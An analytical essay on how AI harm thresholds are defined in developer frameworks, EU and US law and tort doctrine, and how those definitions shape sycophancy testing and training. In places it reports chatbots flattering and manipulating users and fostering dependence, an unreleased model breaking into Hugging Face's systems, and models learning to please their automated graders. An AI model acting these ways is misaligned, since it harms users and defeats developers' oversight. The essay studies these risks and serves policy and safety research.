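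Persuasion could reasonably fail several of these criteria, but that alone does not explain why OpenAI also left it out of the research categories. OpenAI made nuclear capabilities a research category in the same update, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If measurement had been the main problem with persuasion, OpenAI could have made it a research category too. It may instead have judged that persuasion was unlikely to cause severe harm as it defines the term, or decided that the subject belonged with other teams.

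### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months later Google DeepMind took the opposite approach. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in certain high-stakes contexts, and if one could reasonably expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result. A company representative said that DeepMind's new tests for this include studies with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

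The threshold remains in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Before releasing a model that reaches it, DeepMind must judge that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It must support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is under control.

DeepMind sets its critical levels by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. The harm does not have to be new, immediate or irreversible. A campaign that gradually turned a population against vaccination could therefore count, if a model made it possible and the expected harm were large enough.

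DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm. No threat actor is involved in the case of Ruth, the invented user who stopped consulting her friends and now does what her chatbot recommends. So the manipulation threshold would not apply even if there were ten million people like her. DeepMind says other Google safety practices cover risks outside the framework.

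In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", to catch less extreme risks sooner. The tier covers weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), but not manipulation. The company may add levels for other risks as its understanding of them develops. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) had described its manipulation threshold as "exploratory".

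"Severe scale" is also less precise than a number of deaths, so DeepMind has more room to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tier but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment, with little external accountability.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four "systemic risks": weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

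The code sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars for a systemic risk. The risk must stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Under the code, speed and irreversibility can contribute to a risk being systemic, but neither is required. OpenAI requires at least one of them for its tracked categories.

OpenAI signed the code, which brought manipulation back into its official documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, explains how the company meets the code's requirements and California's new AI law. It covers all four of the code's systemic risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as still exploratory.

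In that document, OpenAI commits to withholding a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. Without tiers, it is hard to see how anyone would establish that a model was too manipulative to release. OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework, which omits persuasion, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The code led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk, but OpenAI has not yet specified a level of manipulative capability that would require it to act.

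### Casualty figures in state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a "single incident", to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same figures but mentions only deaths. Both figures are far below the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for severe harm, which are thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.

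New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act uses California's figures and single-incident condition but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so of the two laws, only California's is currently in force.

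Under SB 53, the number of casualties matters only if the harm comes about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. Persuasion is not listed, but manipulation could qualify in some cases, for example if a model acting alone swindled people out of more than $1 billion, since the law counts theft by false pretences.

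The single-incident condition matters most for harms that happen to one person at a time. Suppose an update to a chatbot contributes to 60 suicides over a year, in 60 unconnected conversations. If each death is a separate incident, the largest incident has one victim, and the total is irrelevant. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that releasing the update was the single incident. Even then, the deaths would probably not qualify, because none of them came about in one of the three listed ways.

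Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular chatbots, and some of them will die in circumstances to which a chatbot contributed. If a law counted all such deaths together, it might classify every popular model as a catastrophic risk, and the category would no longer identify the models most likely to cause a disaster. This is a good reason for the condition to exclude separate deaths from this category, but it doesn't settle whether some other rule should count them.

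California already uses a lower threshold for one kind of reporting. A developer must report to the state if it loses control of a model and this causes even one death or bodily injury. Legislators evidently thought a single injury could be worth knowing about even when it fell far short of a catastrophe.

### The case for a high bar

OpenAI says it set its threshold for severe harm so high to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. Testing and safeguards are expensive. To check whether a model has reached a dangerous level, OpenAI may need expert red-teamers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. A company that tried to examine every possible effect of a chatbot this closely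 would probably examine most of them badly.

Developers also have reason to test for irreversible harms first. A developer can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users too much, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. This argument supports testing for catastrophic capabilities before a model's release and relying more on monitoring for harms that the developer can correct later, which is close to OpenAI's position on manipulation. The argument is weaker when the harm is reversible for society but not for the person, because retraining a model doesn't help a user who has already lost their savings or left their spouse on its advice.

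Defenders of a high bar can also argue that a vague category cannot trigger a binding safeguard. To apply the 2023 Critical level for persuasion, a tester would have to establish what each person's interests were and then see whether a model could talk almost anyone into acting against those interests. An executive who wanted to release the model could dispute the result indefinitely.

The Critical level for cybersecurity is easier to test. A model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. According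 to Astra's system card, OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that the model met the threshold and released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

This is good evidence that a defined threshold can change what a company does, though the threshold was not the only cause. OpenAI also stopped a major kind of training for two weeks, which it attributed both to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

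A precise threshold can also lead to a weak commitment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, praises the framework's clearer structure but objects that OpenAI mostly does not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promises to do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to remain more protective than the competitor.

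The argument for a high bar strongly supports testing for pathogens and cyberattacks first. It does not justify leaving persuasion out of OpenAI's research categories, which exist for risks that nobody can yet measure well. Listing persuasion there would commit OpenAI to further research but would not, by itself, block a release.

OpenAI also tests for many harms outside the framework. Astra's system card, for example, includes a test of emotional reliance among users under 18, on which the model did better than its predecessor. But the framework's ban on release does not apply to these tests, so OpenAI can decide what to do about a bad score after seeing it. It released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the drop in its self-harm score.

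## Legal recognition as the test of harm

When a court recognizes an injury, it can make someone pay for it, so judges have been cautious about which injuries they recognize, especially mental ones.

### The psychiatric illness rule

In England, a person who breaks an arm through someone else's carelessness can claim damages without showing that the fracture belongs to a medical category, but a person whose suffering is purely mental must prove a "recognisable psychiatric illness". The phrase comes from *Hinz v Berry* (1970), in which a car hit a woman's family while she was across the road, killing her husband and injuring some of her children. The Court of Appeal upheld damages of £4,000 for the depression she developed, but would not compensate her for grief.

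Hafeez-Baig and English's *Re-thinking the Requirement for a “Recognisable Psychiatric Illness”* traces how the highest courts in England and Australia later confirmed this requirement. Judges feared that people could fake or exaggerate mental suffering, and that courts would compensate trivial upsets. A diagnosis gives judges an outside standard, as it does for AI developers. The UK Parliament has made one exception, which allows certain close relatives of someone wrongfully killed to claim a sum for bereavement. The sum is fixed so that judges don't have to assess how much each relative grieved.

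The Supreme Court of Canada dropped the requirement of a diagnosis in *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017). Mr Saadati seemed uninjured after his truck was hit, but his friends and family testified that his personality had changed. The trial judge found "psychological injuries, including personality change and cognitive difficulties", and awarded him $100,000. An appeal court reversed the award because no expert had identified a recognized illness, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored it.

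The Supreme Court reasoned that people with physical injuries don't have to prove a diagnosis, so requiring one from people with mental injuries gives them less protection "for no principled reason". It also distrusted diagnostic manuals as a legal standard, because psychiatrists disagree about what belongs in them and revise them over time. A judge's task is to assess a person's symptoms and their effects, whatever the condition is called. But the disturbance must still be "serious and prolonged" and go beyond the ordinary annoyances, anxieties and fears of life.

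The obvious worry is unlimited liability. Dabiran-Zohoory's *Saadati v Moorhead, 2017 SCC 28* summarizes the court's answer that the ordinary rules of negligence would contain it. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury, and courts find a duty only where the two parties are closely enough connected. The requirement of a close connection works well for road accidents, which involve few people. It would probably do less to limit claims against a chatbot company, which deals directly with all its users. The main limits there would be the need to prove causation and to show that the injury was "serious and prolonged".

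Hafeez-Baig and English think those words are too vague. They argue that without a diagnosis, the outcome depends on each trial judge's own idea of mental harm. They accept that the English rule wrongly excludes people who suffer more than ordinary distress but have no recognized illness, but they doubt that anyone can write a precise test for such cases. As a compromise, they would keep the requirement of an illness but let a credible expert testify that a condition qualifies before the diagnostic manuals list it. A psychiatrist could then give evidence about "AI-associated psychosis" before it appears in the DSM.

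Ruth, the invented user who now lets a chatbot make her decisions, would lose under either rule. In Canada, the two friends she stopped consulting could testify that she had changed, the kind of evidence that won Mr Saadati his case. The change has also been prolonged, but nothing suggests that she is seriously disturbed.

### Why judges want a simple line

Petrov (2023), in *The Physical-Emotional Distinction in Tort*, defends treating physical and emotional harm differently. Critics say the distinction rests on the outdated idea that mind and body are separate. Petrov replies that judges know emotional harm is real, and use the distinction as a rule of thumb because they have limited time and must turn some claims away. If any setback were enough for a trial, a saxophonist could sue a drummer for being undisciplined. Petrov also argues that replacing "physical" with a more principled term,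 such as "serious" or "autonomy", would not remove the vagueness, because the new term would also be vague.

Almost everyone understands the line between physical and emotional harm, and physical harm is on average easier to verify, but the line also produces odd results. In one old American case, a pedestrian near a collapsing railway bridge recovered damages for nervous shock because dust from the collapse had got into the pedestrian's eyes. Since about 1970, courts in many US states have stopped requiring a physical connection and have asked instead whether the distress is serious, foreseeable or supported by objective evidence. Petrov describes this as judges learning from experience that the old rules were less clear than they looked. After a mistaken HIV diagnosis, for example, lawyers could argue over whether the needle that drew the blood counted as a physical impact.

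Petrov's argument is convincing for courts, where each recognized claim can lead to an expensive trial and the claimant has a motive to exaggerate. An evaluator who studies anonymized conversations has neither problem. A rule meant to limit the number of trials is therefore a poor guide to what developers should measure, though it may be a good guide to when they should pay compensation.

### Concrete injury in US federal courts

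A US federal court has no power to hear a case unless the plaintiff shows a concrete injury. The judge therefore considers harm before considering whether anyone broke the law.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit agency TransUnion had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, after comparing only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez learned of the flag when a car dealer refused to sell to him. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of these people to businesses, and the Supreme Court held that they could sue. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the other 6,332, whose alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files, had suffered no concrete harm from the inaccurate files, even though Congress had given consumers a right to sue over such carelessness.

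Physical injuries and financial losses are concrete harms. An intangible harm counts as concrete if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognized, such as damage to someone's reputation. A risk that has not yet caused any harm is generally not enough for damages.

The law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that these requirements exclude many of the harms companies cause by misusing personal data, including diffuse ones such as anxiety, annoyance or wasted time. Their list of privacy harms also includes damage to relationships and to autonomy, which covers manipulation and the loss of control over one's own information. They propose that courts require proof of harm when a lawsuit aims to compensate victims, but not necessarily when it aims to deter companies from breaking the law.

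The objection to this proposal is that small awards to many people can add up to a total out of proportion to the harm. The jury in *TransUnion* awarded more than $60 million, although the company had sent no misleading report about most of the recipients to anyone. Requiring concrete injury prevents such awards, but it also means that thousands of people whose rights a company has violated may be unable to sue it in federal court.

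*TransUnion* does not bind state courts, where most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are proceeding. It does apply to a proposed federal class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data, one of 13 complaints from October 2026 that Bernard and Hendrix (2026) review in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The ruling would also be an obstacle for a federal class action on behalf of people like Ruth, because their lawyers would have to find a traditional injury that resembles the loss of practice in making decisions.

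### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative practices. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has several conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them.

Consider an invented companion app. When a user tries to cancel his subscription, his virtual girlfriend begs him not to let her die.

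First, the system must use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The plea probably qualifies, since the company built it to exploit guilt. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban, a system can also qualify if it learned manipulative tactics in training without anyone intending it.

Second, the technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. A regulator who can show the effect does not need to prove the aim. But the guidelines exempt lawful persuasion, so showing that the plea persuaded the user is not enough.

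Third, the technique must lead the person to make a decision he would not otherwise have made, which here is keeping his subscription. This means comparing his decision with what he would have done without the technique, the baseline that Feinberg favours.

Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to that person, another person or a group. If the user pays €15 for another month and cancels later, this condition is almost certainly not met. If he spends his savings on the app, or cuts himself off from everyone else and becomes suicidal, the company may have broken the law.

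Process harm is necessary but not sufficient to violate the ban in Article 5. A company can deliberately and successfully manipulate a user without violating it.

The guidelines make the last condition somewhat easier to meet than it sounds. They count psychological harm alongside physical and financial harm, and define it by its effect on mental health and emotional wellbeing, without requiring a diagnosis. According to the guidelines, this harm can build up over time and be hard to see at first. Regulators judging significance should consider severity, cumulative effects, scale, the vulnerability of the people affected, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. One example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. Because the example includes both, it does not settle whether dependence alone would be significant harm.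 The guidelines also give no formula for adding up small effects, and they are not binding on courts.

Commentators have criticized the harm condition since the Commission's first draft. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) objected that harm can accumulate without any single event serious enough to cross the threshold. The final text answers some of this criticism, since it covers effects as well as aims and its preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. But legislators also added the word "significant" to the draft's wording.

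EU consumer law bans some manipulation without requiring significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from materially distorting consumers' economic decisions through unfair practices, so it could well cover the girlfriend's plea. The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies beyond commerce and carries very large fines, which is a reason to reserve it for worse cases. Without some harm condition, the ban might also prohibit useful products. In its guidelines, the Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may feel stress and discomfort, but the Commission does not regard this as significant harm.

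### What the chatbot lawsuits plead

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, defective design and deceptive trade practices. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of them to proceed but dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without disclosing the terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

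The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the first wrongful death case against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o cultivated a psychological dependence in their son, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family (Edelson PC, 2026, the parents' lawyers). Dependence is an important part of their account, but the injury they are suing over is his death.

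Living users have also sued. A group of lawsuits filed in November 2025 concerned seven people, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists the survivors' alleged injuries, including involuntary commitment, damage to their professional reputations, and debt. Two more users, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, sued in October 2026. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to "AI-induced psychosis", and that both are now recovering.

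These plaintiffs describe dependence and manipulation as steps leading to a death, a psychiatric crisis or a financial loss. This is a sensible legal strategy because courts already recognize those injuries, but it makes lawsuits a biased sample of what chatbots do to people. Someone who became dependent on a chatbot and suffered nothing worse would have trouble finding a lawyer, let alone winning.

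Another of the October cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say that philosophical discussions convinced him that life was suffering. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the family's account is right, a filter for methods of self-harm could have missed much of what harmed him. The family will still have to prove that the conversations caused his death, which is difficult because many other teenagers discuss the same ideas and come to no harm.

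The litigation is at an early stage. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. The ruling concerned the overlap with cases in state court (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026) and did not decide what counts as an injury.

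State governments can sue over smaller harms more easily because a state suing under its consumer protection law generally has to show that a company misled or mistreated the public, not that any particular user was injured. In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under such a law, alleging among other things that users "have lost critical thinking skills". Eight more states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The states also cite harm to critical thinking, and present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and builds dependency. Texas filed its own suit that month, calling ChatGPT addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

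The claims in the eight states' complaints against OpenAI are allegations, and most of the examples involve physical harm or things that can lead to it. A state could also win by proving that OpenAI's advertising was misleading, even if no court found that ChatGPT weakens people's thinking.

### Statutes that name self-harm or dependence

Legislators can avoid some of these difficulties by naming a harm and telling companies what to do about it. California did this for self-harm in SB 243, its law on companion chatbots. China went further by including emotional dependence in its interim measures on human-like AI services. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft measures as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, which had focused on controlling content. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains the final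 version article by article.

| | California's SB 243 | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | July 15, 2026 |
| Services covered | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Services that simulate a personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction |
| Self-harm | Operators must publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services | Providers may not encourage self-harm, and must contact a guardian or emergency contact when a life is at risk |
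| Dependence | No general rule, but known minors get a reminder to take a break every three hours | Providers may not induce dependence, and must show reminders to users who seem dependent |
| Reporting | Yearly count of crisis referrals, starting in July 2027 | Safety assessment before launch, and again at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Warnings, suspension of services, and fines of up to about $30,000 |

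An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have done more about dependence by requiring companies to prevent chatbots from using unpredictable rewards and similar features to keep people engaged, but legislators removed this before passing the bill. The $1,000 minimum resembles England's fixed sum for bereavement, since a user does not have to prove how much the harm was worth. But the user must show an "injury in fact", the term federal courts use for the requirement in *TransUnion*. A user who received no crisis referral but was never at risk would probably have no claim.

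The Chinese ban on inducing dependence is harder to interpret. The original wording, reproduced in the Chinese newspaper report *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), lists three things in a single clause: excessively pleasing users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. Read most naturally, the clause means that a provider breaks the rule only if real relationships suffer. That would make it similar to OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance. A separate clause bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Like Article 5 of the AI Act, this clause requires harm, but the harm doesn't have to be significant.

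Even this law might not cover Ruth. It excludes work assistants, educational services and tools that answer factual questions, unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. Ruth asks her chatbot about jobs, flats and her brother, and whether the law covers that would depend on how regulators read it. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that the draft's effect would depend heavily on whether it covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots.

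The power to suspend a service matters more to a large company than the fines, which are trivial. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that three major platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced shortly before the rules took effect that they would suspend their AI agent features. The timing suggests a connection, but the suspensions are not evidence of whether the features were making anyone dependent.

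### Does liability change what companies test?

There is little direct evidence that lawsuits change how developers test their models for harm. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. The lawsuit may well have increased the pressure, but OpenAI had already written in the GPT-5 system card, almost three weeks before the lawsuit, that it was developing ways to measure emotional dependency. Journalists and regulators were also asking questions, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the suit. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, a year after Garcia sued. This was a bigger change, but it restricted the product and did not add a test.

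In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell found little statistical evidence that lawsuits had made widely sold products safer. They argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already give manufacturers strong incentives to make safe products. Their argument is weaker for harms that customers overlook or even enjoy, since people are unlikely to stop using a chatbot because it agrees with them too much.

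Liability could also discourage testing. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will demand developers' safety evaluations and red-teaming records. A company that measures dependence and finds a lot of it creates evidence that it knew about the problem. In September 2025, former Meta employees told the US Senate that the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked internal research on children's safety in virtual reality, which Meta denied. But a company that never measured dependence may struggle to convince a jury that it took reasonable care. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that in June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states for records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged. If courts and regulators keep asking for such records, having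 none may become riskier than having them.

Statutes can affect measurement more directly by specifying what companies must record. Under SB 243, operators will have to count crisis referrals, so they will have figures on suicidal users but not necessarily on dependent ones. In China, the mandatory safety assessment covers how long people use a service and how the provider handles extreme situations. Providers there must also recognize signs of dependence to show the required reminders, which gives them a reason to develop a measure of dependence.

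## How definitions of harm decide what is tested and trained

A harm threshold changes a model only after people turn it into tests and training data. Typically, someone writes a definition of the harm, and people label example conversations as harmful or harmless. The developer then builds an automated grader, usually another language model, and checks it against the labels. The developer combines the grader's results into a score, which managers consider when they decide whether to release the model. The developer can also use the grader to provide reward during training, so that the model learns to write replies that the grader scores well. The order of these steps varies, because developers often use one model's scores to train the next.

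### Sycophancy, from definition to reward

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers most of these steps for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Anthropic took a million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, the user wanted advice on a personal decision, such as whether to take a job or move across the world.

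Under Anthropic's definition, Claude should be willing to push back, keep its position when challenged, praise ideas only as much as they deserve, and speak frankly regardless of what the user wants to hear. Claude fails, for example, if it agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had a Claude model grade the conversations. Staff checked a few of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had given them permission to read.

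The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic decided to work on relationships, which had the most sycophantic conversations. They made up 12% of the advice conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Users also argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other topics, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did (18% against 9%).

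Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways users pressure Claude, such as criticizing its first answer or giving a lot of one-sided detail. For each conversation, the model in training wrote two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and gave the new models the first part of each, presenting the earlier replies as their own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other topics too. Anthropic can't tell how much of this came from the new training data, since a lot else changed between the two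 models. Claude models also did the grading in both training and testing, so Opus 4.7 may partly have learned to write replies that Claude graders score highly.

### Where harms drop out

Anthropic chose sycophancy because it is an established problem. The company also wants Claude to preserve users' autonomy, but it describes that principle as more nuanced and has only begun to monitor it. A chatbot that always gave blunt, accurate advice could get a perfect score for avoiding sycophancy, even with someone like Ruth, the invented user who lets a chatbot make her decisions.

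To test for Ruth's problem, a developer would have to write down how much advice is too much. Raters would probably disagree about where that point is, so their labels would conflict, and nobody could check whether a grader was applying the definition correctly. Managers could reasonably refuse to delay a release over such an unreliable score. Using the score as a training reward would be even riskier, because the model would learn the grader's mistakes. Keeping only the examples on which raters agreed could make the grader more reliable, but it would remove most of the borderline cases. Each of these choices is sensible, but together they mean that nobody tests for the harm.

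Testing and training can also miss a severe harm if the definition covers only a different one. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company's first safeguards prioritized acute self-harm. As a result, if a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock, ChatGPT might not recognize the danger and could subtly encourage him by responding with curiosity.

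Evaluations that examine conversations one at a time can also miss harms that show up only across many. Anthropic kept one conversation per user, which was a good decision for its purpose because it stopped heavy users from dominating the results. But if Ruth had asked for advice 40 times that spring, the researchers would have seen at most one of those conversations, and neither a human labeller nor an automated grader would have found anything wrong with it. In training, even if a developer learned in autumn that Ruth had stopped consulting her friends, they would have no obvious way to decide which of the chatbot's replies to penalize.

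OpenAI found that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. A developer who tests only short exchanges will therefore overestimate how safe the model is.

If nobody has defined a harm, it will probably still be noticed if users dislike it, because they complain, but it is much harder to notice if they enjoy it. Human raters may prefer flattering replies, just as users do, and users' approval raises the scores that managers see before a release. Anthropic researchers have found that users give higher ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions. If a developer trains a model on such ratings, the model may learn to cause more of the harm.

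### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

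OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them on qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

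A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval, where *w* is the weight the developer gives to users' approval. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Reward for the frank reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
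| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher overall once *w* exceeds one third. If two changes each add 0.2 to the weight, a developer who tests them separately will see the frank reply win both times, but a model trained with both changes will learn to flatter. The frank reply still scores higher on the quality signal, but that signal no longer has enough weight to decide the outcome.

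Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a release, mostly checked whether a model might help a malicious user, though they also covered some high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.

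The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom said it "felt" slightly off. None specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over a few people's impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI already had a definition, since its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and others at the company were researching emotional reliance. But the release process had no test for sycophancy, so nobody had a score to compare with the A/B test results.

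The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a release even if it could not measure them precisely. This concession is important because it lets OpenAI act on a harm that has not met any numerical threshold. But managers could easily break the promise, since OpenAI did not specify how many testers would have to be uneasy, or how uneasy, to stop a release.

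In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the episode on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give far more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but it would not help Ruth, who would probably be as satisfied with her chatbot in autumn as she was in spring.

### Testing since the rollback

OpenAI later measured sycophancy. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article, reports that the share of sycophantic replies in OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Those two figures are relative, so outsiders can't tell from them how much sycophancy remained.

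Sycophancy is harder to track in OpenAI's latest system cards. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has separate headings for hallucinations, deceptive interactions with users and mental health, but its chapters on safety, health and alignment have no heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it under another name, but a separate score would make it easier to compare sycophancy across models.

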